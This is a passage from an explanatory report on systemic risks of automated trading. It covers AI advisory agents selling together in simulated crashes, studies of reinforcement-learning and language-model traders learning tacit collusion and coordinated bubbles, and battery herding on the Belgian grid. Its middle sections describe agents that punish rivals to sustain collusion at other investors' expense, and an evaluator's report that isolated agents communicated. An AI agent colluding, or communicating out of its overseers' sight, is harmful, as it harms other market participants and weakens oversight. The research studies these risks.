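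In the simulation's main result, agents that managed 1% of the market pushed the index down by at least 0.62% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The figure rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% at 15%. Another set of runs with apparently the same 5% baseline gives 1.95%, so these figures are approximate. Under the square-root law, each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, and selling never escalated out of control. Kohli also built an index to predict these falls from data that a regulator could obtain, and it was just as accurate without κ. In this simulation, then, the harm comes mostly from many agents selling at the same time, and sales that trigger further sales add little.

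Speed and timing affected the size of the worst falls. Kohli gave the same views to an older kind of automated adviser, which reviews each client once every 21 trading days on staggered dates. The always-on agents caused worst-case falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older adviser did. Average volatility hardly changed, at 19.7% a year with agents managing 15% of the market and 19.5% with none, so a regulator who watched only average volatility would see no warning.

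Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, when these shares fell 39.7%, the agents deepened the fall by another 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the low about 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and bought back before prices reached the bottom.

### Why one dominant model did not deepen the market's fall

Surprisingly, market-wide selling did not increase when more clients used the same model. When clients went from fully independent views to a single provider, the worst falls in the index stayed about the same or became slightly smaller.

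Most opinions about shares are comparisons between companies, so an agent that comes to prefer one company to another sells the second to buy the first. If every agent does this, one share rises sharply and the other falls sharply while the index barely moves, much as in early August 2007. When Kohli made the agents act more boldly on their views, the largest agent-driven moves in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, but the worst falls in the index stayed almost the same, at 1.95% and 1.86%.

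The slight decrease comes from the square-root law. For example, agents might have bought 9 units too many of one share and sold 9 units too many of another, moving their prices by +3 and −3. Every agent then cuts its risk, and together they sell 4 units of each share. The imbalances become +5 and −13, with price effects of +2.2 and −3.6, so prices fall by 0.7 on average. Without the earlier imbalances, the same sales would have lowered both prices by 2. When Kohli repeated the simulation with price effects directly proportional to the amount sold, the decrease became indistinguishable from zero.

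This finding holds only when a model's mistakes concern which shares to own. Kohli also tested a mistake about the market as a whole, by making some agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. The index fell by 1.05% when the error affected a provider with 80% of clients, by 0.67% for a provider with 40%, and by 0.19% for one of ten equal providers. Concentration therefore matters for this kind of failure, which is closer to the one that worries Nagaraj and Lee. But when all providers took in the same false news, the index fell by about 1.2% whether clients were concentrated with one provider or split equally among ten.

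Another reason for caution is that Kohli's agents follow equations, and the rule that tells them to cut risk is the same whichever model they use. A real agent built on a language model might decide for itself when to leave the market. Agents with the same model could then all sell at once, and shared opinions would no longer be separate from synchronised selling.

### Which remedies worked in the simulation

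Kohli compared each remedy with the 5% baseline, using the same clients and the same market history:

| Remedy | Change in worst agent-driven falls | Change in clients' risk-adjusted return (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 |
| More personal advice (*h* = 0.8) | +6% (±3) | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in agents' views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 |
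| Risk rules with varied settings | −52% (±6) | −0.02 |
| Limit on agents' combined daily trading | −35% (±4) | 0.00 |
| Spread orders, varied settings and trading limit | −63% (±4) | +0.36 |

The effective remedies all change how and when agents trade, without changing their assessments of the market. Most of the benefit comes from varying the agents' settings. Each client still has a risk limit, but one agent might sell at 11% volatility and another at 14%, so they no longer sell on the same day. The same approach would have spread out the pauses of May 2010. The trading limit is less attractive alone, because it restricted agents on about 15% of days. Combined with the other two measures, it applied on fewer than 1% of days, and the three together cut the worst falls by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions. The benefit to clients was less reliable and may be zero.

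Whether varied settings or slower orders work better also depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, varied settings reduced the worst falls by 65% and slower orders reduced them by 19%. When every agent had a drawdown control, slower orders reduced them by 34% and varied settings had no clear effect. Drawdown controls are already somewhat out of step, because clients who hold different amounts of shares reach a 15% loss at different times. Differing holdings therefore give real protection, but a volatility target removes much of it, because all the agents measure the same market's volatility in the same way.

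Regulators would learn little about market-wide selling by counting model suppliers. Kohli's index combines the agents' total daily buying and selling with market volatility and the effect of orders on prices. Across 80 simulated markets that Kohli had held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in later worst-case falls, while supplier concentration explained none. Real markets may behave differently, because the simulation covers only large US shares and leaves out professional traders who might buy when agents sell, or sell just ahead of them.

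### Do language models trade like people?

Experiments with actual language models fill part of this gap. In a classic laboratory game, each player gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier players did, and then decides whether to buy. People often ignore their own hint and copy the others. Language models have mostly followed their own hints, although instructions to maximise profit can lead them to copy when copying is profitable. This is reassuring about one cause of bubbles, but not about monoculture, because the players in the game receive different hints. Agents that use the same model to read the same news start with the same hint, so they will act alike even if each ignores the others.

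Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, let language models influence one another through the price, which each model's decision affects and the others see before they decide again. In experiments of this type with people, prices tend to settle if high forecasts push the price down, and to swing widely if high forecasts push it up, as they do in a share market. The models reproduced that broad difference and, like people, were not perfectly rational. They also varied less from one another than people do, which suggests that a crowd of agents may not contain enough dissenters.

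Giving agents different instructions can restore some of the variety. In a simulated stock market that Alejandro Lopez-Lira described in 2025, language models prompted to act as value investors, momentum traders or market makers kept to those roles. A value investor buys when the price falls below an estimate of what the share is worth, whereas a momentum trader buys because the price is rising. The market produced bubbles as well as ordinary price discovery. The mix of prompts should therefore affect how far a bubble grows, and many firms with similar prompts could create one even if their models differed.

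Collodel (2025), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, found similar evidence in a test on real events. He gave 30 language-model traders different attitudes to risk, biases and ways of reading the news, then had them read 283 European Central Bank press conferences and forecast euro interest rates. The more the traders disagreed about a conference, the more uncertain the real market tended to be, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Language-model traders can evidently hold a range of opinions. But these traders were deliberately made different, whereas customers of an investment app may well keep the default settings, which could make their agents more alike.

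Giving everyone a separate agent can also cause problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (November 2026) simulated four settings in which users drew on a shared resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served them all. Liquidity is also a shared resource, and an agent serving one client has little reason to leave any for the others, though these results don't show that a single agent should run a stock market.

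### What the Bank of England has seen and what it expects

The Bank of England's accounts of how firms use AI have changed less than its warnings. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) describes algorithmic trading firms using well-established techniques, such as decision trees, to improve their predictions. Autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. That October, Jonathan Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the whole financial system.

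In April 2026, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. In June, Breeden added in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record*, published in November, still describes the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited.

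Private investors may be further along in adopting AI. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Most of these people presumably still place their own orders. They can act slowly or ignore the advice, which makes it less likely that they will all sell within the same hour.

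The forecasts are more pessimistic. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) examined how AI models might threaten financial stability. Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* quotes his warning of an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market". The Bank's April 2025 assessment similarly predicted that more advanced trading strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and behave alike under stress. By November 2026 the Committee was also considering ordinary bank customers. It reasoned that even if every agent does what its owner wants, many agents could react to the same news by moving deposits or investments at once, leaving banks and authorities less time to respond. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall also warned that month that autonomous agents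 could threaten the supply of liquidity and collude.

The Bank of England had more urgent concerns than AI trading agents in mid-2026. The summary of its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) focuses on cyberattacks and operational failures when it discusses the latest AI models. Its warning about correlated positions is about investors who had bought AI companies' shares, often with borrowed money, because prices were rising.

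Part of that warning came true in the autumn. AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections, and the Committee found that some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting positions they had financed with debt. In South Korea, exchange-traded funds that multiply the market's daily return also added to the selling, under a fixed rule. Suppose such a fund has $100 of investors' money and holds $200 of shares. If shares fall by 10%, it has $180 of shares and $80 of investors' money. To keep its holdings at twice its investors' money, it must sell $20 of shares, and every other fund of its kind also has to sell into the falling market. This selling needs no language model, and it is consistent with Kohli's finding that shared rules for cutting risk matter more to the whole market than shared opinions.

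The Bank is now studying whether language-model agents would add to such selling. In *Project Logos* (2026), it is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, to observe language models acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market. BIS says they plan to compare the models with agents that follow simple rules, identify what makes the models' behaviour correlated, and examine whether they amplify a shock. Breeden has suggested that the simulations could also test remedies, such as market-wide kill switches and agents whose goals include market stability. The project was still under way in June 2026. Unlike Kohli's simulation, it could show whether agents that decide for themselves when to sell would sell at the same time.

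## Can trading agents learn to collude without being told to?

The agents in Kohli's simulation sold together without reacting to one another. Programs that learn from the results of their own trades can also adapt to their rivals, and this may lead to tacit collusion, in which each program trades less than it could and all of them earn more at other investors' expense. Tacit collusion appears readily in simulated markets, but nobody has demonstrated it in a live financial market. In many of the simulations, nothing would stop one trader from exploiting the others' restraint.

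### Why restraint can pay

Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at €100 is really worth €112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by €1, and both pay the final price. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price reaches €108 and each earns €16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at €106 and each earns €18,000. The table gives their profits in thousands of euros, with A's first:

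| | B buys 3,000 | B buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 3,000 | 18 and 18 | 15 and 20 |
| A buys 4,000 | 20 and 15 | 16 and 16 |

A and B each earn more by buying 4,000, whatever the other does. If they meet only once, both will therefore buy 4,000. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium because neither trader can gain by changing its own order alone.

If they meet every day, cheating can cost more than it brings in. A trader who breaks the pattern gains 2 today. If both then buy 4,000 for the next *T* days, the cheat earns 16 instead of 18 on each of them. When a trader values tomorrow's profit at δ times today's, cheating does not pay if

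$$2 \le 2\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T)$$

With δ at 0.95, one day of punishment costs 1.9, which is slightly too little to deter cheating, but two days cost 3.7, which is enough. The threat is believable because each trader would buy 4,000 anyway once cooperation had broken down.

Traders on an exchange usually can't see who placed which order. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that traders can still sustain collusion by watching the price. In the example, €106 suggests that both traders held back, and €107 suggests that one of them cheated. Under a price-trigger strategy, each trader holds back until the price passes a threshold, then trades aggressively for a while as punishment. This works if other people's random orders move the price by ten cents or so. If those orders often move it by €5, the traders can't detect a single cheat, and they would mostly punish each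 other for random price changes.

The experimental work on learning programs goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020). The researchers made two reinforcement-learning programs rival sellers in a simulated market, and the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated by cutting its own, although nobody had programmed it to, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Forcing one program to cut its price and observing how its rival responds has since become the standard test for collusion.

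### A simulated market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the question to financial markets. In each period of their simulation, traders buy and sell a new asset that pays out at the end of the period, much like an option on its last day. Two speculators know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to its value. Another group of investors, who could be small investors trading on price charts or pension funds hedging a risk, ignores news and buys more when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent each one, and sets the price. The design extends Albert Kyle's 1985 model.

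Each speculator is a program that uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's value now and its value and price in the previous period. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

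$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\left[\pi + \rho\,\max Q_{\text{next}}\right]$$

Here π is the profit the program has just made, max *Q*<sub>next</sub> is the best entry for the situation that follows, and ρ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profits. The forgetting rate α is 0.01, so an entry of 100 followed by an experience worth 40 becomes 99.4. The program chooses orders at random at first, then gradually switches to those with the highest entries. By the time the random choices have stopped, it has tried each order size about 1.3 million times. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for every setting and ended each session only when no program's strategy had changed for a million periods.

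They measured collusion by where profits lie between competition and a perfect cartel:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi_{\text{learned}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{cartel}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}$$

Δ averaged about 0.75 when there was little random trading. But profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would earn an eighth more than competing traders in such a market. In the two-trader example, a Δ of 0.75 would mean each trader buys 3,500 shares and earns €17,500.

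Prices also become less accurate. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of the speculators' orders by the variance of the random ones. They measure mispricing by the average gap between price and true value. In the example, cutting each purchase from 4,000 to 3,500 shares makes prices 23% less informative and widens the gap from €4 to €5. In the simulations, prices also became less informative, mispricing increased, and the market became less liquid.

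Each speculator earned about 54 units per period, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108 in total. Those investors would have lost most of that even if the speculators had competed, because each speculator would still have earned about 49.

### Punishment triggered by the price

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, nearly all sessions ended with the programs punishing deviations. The researchers showed this by waiting until the programs had settled and then disturbing the price with an unexpected order from the noise traders. The responses were consistent with a threshold rule. An order of about 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on average, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to roughly equally aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker burst in the period after that.

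The researchers then forced one speculator to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more, and its rival lost money. In the next period both traded aggressively and did worse than usual. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the previous period's price from the programs' memory. The programs then could not learn to punish, and Δ fell to zero.

Punishment can arise from the learning process without anyone designing it. Early on, both programs trade at random, and large orders do better on average against a random rival. Both programs therefore start to favour large orders, which push the price far from its usual level and keep profits low. When the price is moderate, a large order leads back to extreme prices and low profits, so the table entry for a large order at a moderate price falls. The entry for a small order hardly changes, because the program rarely places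 one, and eventually the large order's entry drops below it. Both programs then switch to small orders, and the better profits reinforce the switch. After an extreme price, however, large orders still have the highest entry. This leftover from training acts as the punishment, even though neither table contains any information about a rival.

This kind of collusion can work only if the price reveals what the speculators did. Heavy random trading hides their orders. Less obviously, so does a shortage of investors who ignore news, because the market maker then sets the price mainly by inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. To avoid giving away what they know, speculators have to keep their orders small relative to the random ones, so the price again reveals little about what either of them did. In the 2024 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues point out the paradox that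 accurate prices help the programs monitor each other, but the resulting collusion makes prices less accurate.

### A learning error that looks like restraint

With heavy random trading, the programs also earned more than they would have by competing, but for a different reason. When the asset is worth more than usual, a program might test a large purchase. If noise traders happen to buy heavily at the same moment, the price jumps and the program takes a big loss. It then lowers its estimate of the profit from large purchases and stops making them, so the estimate is never corrected. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a windfall and repeats the order, and later results bring the estimate back to a realistic level. Only bad luck has a lasting effect, so the programs abandon the orders with the most variable results, which are the large ones.

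A high forgetting rate makes this worse. At a rate of 0.01, half the weight in an entry comes from its last 69 updates, which are too few to average out heavy noise. When Dou and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.001 in the noisy market, Δ fell to between 0.1 and 0.2.

The forced-deviation test clearly separates the two cases. In the noisy market, a speculator that the researchers made to trade more aggressively earned more at its rival's expense, and the rival did nothing about it. The two kinds of restraint also respond differently to changes in the market:

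| | Price-trigger punishment | Shared learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | Little random trading, many investors who ignore news | Heavy random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Rival's response to a forced deviation | Aggressive trading in the next period | None |
| Effect of more random trading on Δ | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | Δ rises | Almost none |

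*AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for a 2026 European Central Bank forum, calls the two "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". He argues that both should concern regulators because both reduce liquidity and make prices less informative. Both do cause this damage, but how long it would last depends on the cause. A firm that improved its program's learning would remove the error and earn more as a result, but it could not escape a rival's punishment so easily.

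Market makers' programs can make a similar mistake. Colliard, in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, describes simulations in which learning programs that quote prices stop trying other prices too soon. They settle on prices that look profitable but are not competitive, so investors pay more to trade.

Critics object to calling any of this collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about ordinary usage and much of competition law, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. The traders must earn more than they would in competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. That definition covers the learning error, whereas a stricter one would also require the traders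 to punish deviation.

### Agents that plan ahead

Ordinary Q-learning programs respond to past results. In a follow-up project, the same three economists gave their speculators a planning module, which predicts how today's trades will affect later opportunities. They also added trend-following investors, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every pricing error. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports that the speculators learned to create bubbles together.

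Suppose good news raises a share's value from €100 to €105. The speculators buy until the price reaches €108. Trend followers buy because the price is rising and push it to €112, and the speculators sell to them near the top. The price then falls back to €105. In slides on the project, Goldstein (2026) calls the end of this process a "crash-like reversal". The same scheme works downwards after bad news.

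Coordinating on a bubble is harder than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each speculator does best by selling before the others. The threat of punishment is also weaker, because a speculator who defects before a large bubble has formed loses little when the others stop cooperating. When trend following was strong, the programs still managed to coordinate by using what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate form of the punishment described above.

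This result matters more for systemic risk than the earlier ones. Ordinary collusion slightly raises the cost of trading, but coordinated bubbles make prices unstable and could set off the kind of forced selling that worsened the crypto crash of October 2025. The result also depends on more assumptions, including that speculators know the true value and that many investors keep following trends however often they lose money.

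### Two sellers with the same deadline

A fund that needs to sell a large holding usually leaves the timing to an execution algorithm, as Waddell & Reed did in 2010. When two such algorithms sell the same stock, each one's sales lower the price for the other. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) models this as a game in which two algorithms must each sell 100 shares in ten steps.

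The cheapest plan for the pair is for each to sell 10 shares at every step. But if one program sells evenly, the other gains by selling early, before the price has fallen. In the competitive outcome, both sell early, and the paper's formulas give sales of about 19 shares each in the first step and 4 in the last. Pushing down the price then costs about 13.7 on a holding worth 1,000, compared with 13.0 if both sell evenly, so cooperation could save them at most 5% of their costs.

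The experiment varied what the programs could observe. Programs that had to choose their whole schedule in advance learned the competitive one. Programs that could see the current price broadly did the same, even after the researchers redesigned the network to give the price more influence. When the programs could also use the earlier prices and their own earlier trades from the same ten steps, both sold more slowly and at lower cost than in competition in most of the ten runs. Longer training, up to 60,000 rounds of the game, neither brought them all the way to even selling nor returned them to the competitive schedule.

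Memory matters because a price of €9.90, for example, can result from steady selling or one sudden sale, and only the earlier prices show which. But the May study did not establish whether the programs used their memory to punish each other.

Koulouris and Campajola tested this directly in their autumn paper, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026). Ten new pairs of programs played the game 40,000 times each, and all ten paid less than in competition. To find out how a cheat could profit, the researchers then trained a new program against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule. They forced the new program's first trade on one member of each original pair and let both members continue as they had learned. The other member sold more in steps two to five, which lowered the price while the cheat still had shares to sell. In every pair, whichever member cheated, this response cost the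 cheat more than it had gained.

Retaliating cost the other program almost nothing on average, although it could have earned more by responding less harshly. That makes this the clearest evidence so far of punishment between trading programs. However, the setting favoured learning to punish, because the researchers had removed practically all random price movement and so the rival caused every unexpected fall. Dou and colleagues' results suggest that punishment would be much harder to learn with ordinary market noise. The experiment also tested only one way of cheating.

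### Language models: high profits, few punishments

Several research groups have reported that AI agents built on language models keep prices high when they compete as sellers. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether anything sustains those prices. They copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one period. They kept all the random draws the same, so any later difference between the two markets had to come from the rival's response. When they checked the method on agents instructed to punish cheating, it generally detected the punishment. It failed for one model that could see only the market's total orders and reacted to false alarms instead.

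Tran and Yu first applied the test to Q-learning programs in a version of Kyle's trading market. The programs held back 86% as much as a cartel would, but when one cheated, its rivals never responded, so cheating was profitable. A program that considered only its current profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held back even more. This supports Dou and colleagues' account of the learning error. In a market with little noise, the rivals did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This does not contradict Dou and colleagues' study, which predicts that punishment will fail in markets without investors who ignore news, because Tran and Yu's market has no such investors.

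In one setting, small language models that learned to trade against copies of themselves earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. But they had only learned to order the exact number that their prompt gave as the asset's value. They did not respond to cheating, and they placed the same orders when they were the only trader. In a market of a different size, the same habit would have looked like fierce competition.

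The training partner made a large difference in a second game, in which the models set prices for a product. Some trained against a rival that copied their last price, so undercutting it never raised profits for long, and these models learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. Others trained against a rival that often undercut them, and they learned to match its cuts. Paired with copies of themselves, the two kinds of model charged almost identical prices and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so someone who saw only prices and profits could not have told them apart. But a seller that cut its price by 10% gained against the first kind in all three training runs and lost against the second kind in four of nine.

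None of the language models discovered the price war that would have stopped the cheating rival, even though it would have been profitable. They tried one only 5 to 23 times in some 40,000 opportunities. When the researchers forced a price war at one opportunity in ten, the models learned it, but most used it only in situations like those they had practised in. Better exploration could therefore make future agents better at colluding.

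Models that received instructions but no such training colluded even less. Those trading in the simulated market never punished a rival and earned competitive profits or less. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, traded at about the competitive level. Among the models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 responded to cheating more strongly than ordinary profit-seeking would explain. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many models wrote about price wars they never started, so their stated plans are poor evidence of collusion.

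The study did not include the most capable models of late 2026 or agents that can use other software. Most of its training runs used very small models. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against earlier claims of collusion than evidence that future agents will not collude.

### Long training, identical programs and simple markets

The training times in these studies are very long. Dou and colleagues' sessions lasted between 20 million and about 50 billion periods. At one period a second, that is between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. No trading firm would let a program lose money in a real market for that long, but a firm could train the program in a simulation first. The important question is then what happens when separately trained programs meet.

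*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) examined this in a price-setting game. It cites earlier studies in which collusion faded when trained programs met new partners and took about 40,000 rounds to return, or about 11 hours at one round a second. In the paper's own experiments, each player chose both a trained program and a rule for how it should keep learning. When the players had equal costs, high prices could be a stable result for Q-learning, for language models and for a simpler learning method. Among Q-learning programs, collusion weakened when they had less time together or began with low expectations of cooperation. Unequal costs suppressed much of the collusion, which seriously limits the findings because real firms rarely have equal costs. Trading firms differ at least as much, in speed, fees and the size of the positions they can hold.

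Collusion does not require identical programs. Dou and colleagues paired speculators with forgetting rates from 0.001 to 0.1. In the market with little noise, Δ stayed between about 0.3 and 0.8 for every combination. Profits from the learning error varied more in the noisy market. When a careful learner with a rate of 0.001 was paired with a careless one with a rate of 0.1, the careful learner's Δ was about 1.2, more than its share of a cartel's profits, and the careless learner's was about 0.1.

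This gap gives firms a strong reason to improve their programs, and if both do, most of the extra profit disappears. Dou and colleagues argue that this may not happen. When their programs could choose their own forgetting rates, both could settle on crude learning because it earned the pair more. But real firms compete for engineers and computing power, and a developer who finds a better learning method has good reason to use it. The learning error therefore seems the less likely of the two to survive among professional traders.

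More competitors also make collusion harder. In the low-noise market, Δ fell as the number of speculators rose from four to nine. Real markets are open to newcomers, and a firm that took no part in the learning could spot the underpriced share and buy it.

The simulated speculators also have the unrealistic advantage of all knowing exactly what the asset is worth. If a price is higher than expected, they can attribute it to either random orders or a rival. Real traders have different and incomplete information. A rival that buys more than usual may be cheating or may have better information, and a program that punished every such purchase would often be trading against someone who knew more.

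Goldstein is less worried about applying laboratory results to markets. He argues that experiments on people may fail to predict behaviour outside the laboratory, but that AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". This supports the claim that the same program would follow the same learning rule in both places, but the rule could still lead to different results, because the results above change with the amount of noise, the number of traders and what each can observe.

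### Has anyone observed it in a live market?

No study has shown learning programs colluding in a live financial market. Goldstein explains that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms, so they cannot compare markets with and without the algorithms. In the 2024 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues mention a remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that high-frequency trading programs were already starting to cooperate without human involvement. Dou and colleagues describe their own work as a proof of concept.

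The nearest evidence from real commerce is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Dou and colleagues cite as showing that pricing algorithms can lead to higher prices. But petrol stations post their prices publicly, so anyone can see which station is cheaper. On most exchanges, traders see orders without names, which makes it harder to detect a trader who breaks from the collusion.

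Better data would be of limited help. Even the account-level records that Kirilenko's team used to study the Flash Crash show only what traders did, not how they would have responded if a rival had traded more aggressively. It would also be hard to tell whether an extra profit of 10% came from collusion, skill, or sensible caution in a thin market. Tran and Yu suggest testing deployed agents in a replica of their market, or comparing responses to deviations across similar markets.

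Agents may be able to coordinate through messages as well as price signals. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, though not in a market. Tran and Yu gave one of their language models a message channel in the trading game, and most of its messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and when the researchers made one trader cheat, the others carried on as before.

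## Can automated responses to electricity prices unbalance the grid?

Programs on the grid can act together without any information about one another, because many of them follow the same price. When it jumps, they all change how much electricity they feed in or take out. This usually helps, because a high price means the grid is short of power. In a simulation of the Belgian grid, however, large numbers of batteries overshot, turning shortages into surpluses and back again within minutes. Grid operators take the risk seriously, but what they have recorded so far is milder and has several possible causes.

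### Paying companies to leave their schedules

Implicit balancing turns the imbalance price from a penalty into a source of income. Suppose the grid is short of power and the imbalance price is €240 per MWh. A battery owner whose schedule is zero discharges 10 MW for a quarter-hour, which creates a surplus of 2.5 MWh and earns €600. The owner does this without placing an order or being asked by the grid operator. If the grid instead has too much power and the price ends at −€50 per MWh, the owner pays €125.

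The alternative is explicit balancing, in which a company sells reserves to the grid operator and the operator decides when to use them. Elia, Belgium's grid operator, uses both methods, as Claeys (2026) explains in *Welke waarde heeft flexibiliteit vanuit het standpunt van de hoogspanningsnetbeheerder?* Elia's secondary reserves are automatic. They receive a new instruction every four seconds and have five minutes to reach full output. Its tertiary reserves are manual, have 12.5 minutes to reach full output, and run for a whole quarter-hour.

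### Belgium's experience since 2012

Implicit balancing pays only if a company gets a good price for a surplus that helps the grid. Under its old rules, Elia paid 92% of the market price, according to *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026), a report for the Swedish research organisation Energiforsk. If the market price was €100, a company with a surplus during a shortage earned €92, less than it could have made by selling the electricity the day before. Companies that happened to be helping therefore went back to their schedules, which made the shortage worse, and Elia often needed emergency support from neighbouring grid operators.

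In 2012 Elia switched to a single imbalance price for surpluses and shortages, based on the most expensive reserve it had used. Greenhouse owners with small plants that produce both heat and electricity were among the first to respond. These plants, totalling about 500 MW, began to follow the price and provided up to 200 MW of support in real time. Elia had not planned this but liked the result, and in 2013 it changed its contracts so that larger companies could take part. It excluded purely financial traders, who own no equipment that could correct a shared mistake, and kept the right to order companies back to their schedules.

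Belgium has added 14 gigawatts of renewable power since 2009, on a grid with a peak demand of about 10 gigawatts. Imbalances nevertheless returned to their 2009 level and stayed there, and Elia did not have to buy more reserves. Some of the balancing comes from equipment that could not easily provide reserves. Elia's *"Real-time price" design note II* (2025) gives the example of a factory that can cut its consumption when prices are very high, but only if its order book allows. The factory can't promise this in advance, but it can respond to the price without a separate contract. Such responses can be cheaper than the reserves they replace.

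It is unclear how much of Belgium's success is due to implicit balancing. Germany formally forbids it, although Tolstrup and colleagues see strong signs that companies do it anyway. German wind and solar capacity has grown sixfold since 2008, while automatic and manual reserves have halved. Researchers attribute this mainly to heavy trading close to delivery, cooperation among the four grid operators and better weather forecasts. Similar improvements may have helped Belgium. Hebb presented the Belgian case for Elia in 2017, so the account is not fully independent. Still, the greenhouse plants changed their behaviour soon after the price changed, which is good evidence that the incentive works.

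### How a two-minute delay causes overshoot

Elia publishes an imbalance price every minute, but about two minutes late, so a fast battery may respond fully to a shortage that no longer exists.

Suppose the grid is 100 MW short and 250 MW of batteries follow the published price. They discharge at full power when it indicates a shortage and charge at full power when it indicates a surplus. Leaving reserves aside, this happens:

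| Minutes | Published price reflects | Batteries | Actual imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Earlier conditions | Idle | −100 MW |
| 2–4 | Shortage of 100 MW | Discharge 250 MW | +150 MW |
| 4–6 | Surplus of 150 MW | Charge 250 MW | −350 MW |
| 6–8 | Shortage of 350 MW | Discharge 250 MW | +150 MW |
| 8–10 | Surplus of 150 MW | Charge 250 MW | −350 MW |

The imbalance keeps alternating between +150 and −350 MW, reversing every two minutes. Over a full cycle it still averages −100 MW, as it did before the batteries responded, but its average size, ignoring direction, has risen from 100 to 250 MW. Automatic reserves that need up to five minutes to reach full output would struggle to follow these swings.

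With only 80 MW of batteries, the shortage would have shrunk to 20 MW and stayed there. The 250 MW fleet could have eliminated the shortage by discharging at 40% of full power. But no owner knows how many others are responding, and each earns more at full power while the price remains high. Shortening the price delay to one minute would make the swings twice as frequent and leave them just as large, because their size depends on how much power switches at once.

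### A simulation of Belgium with more batteries

Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, tested whether this could happen under realistic conditions. Their simulator replays Belgium's imbalances from 2023 with imaginary batteries added. Each minute, it combines the batteries' output with the recorded imbalance and selects the cheapest reserves from companies' actual bids, using manual reserves only when the automatic ones run out. It then calculates a price from all the reserves used since the quarter-hour began. The batteries receive this price after a delay, and their response changes the next imbalance.

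Each battery discharges at full power above one price threshold, charges at full power below another, and does nothing in between. It can run for two hours at full power and has limits on how often it may charge and discharge. The researchers set the thresholds using imbalance prices from 2022. For one-fifth of the total capacity, they sought only the highest expected profit. For the rest, they also sought to avoid the worst 5% of outcomes, giving this moderate weight for three-fifths of the total and heavy weight for the remaining fifth. The batteries with the most cautious settings responded only to more extreme prices. None of the settings accounted for how a battery's own response would affect the price.

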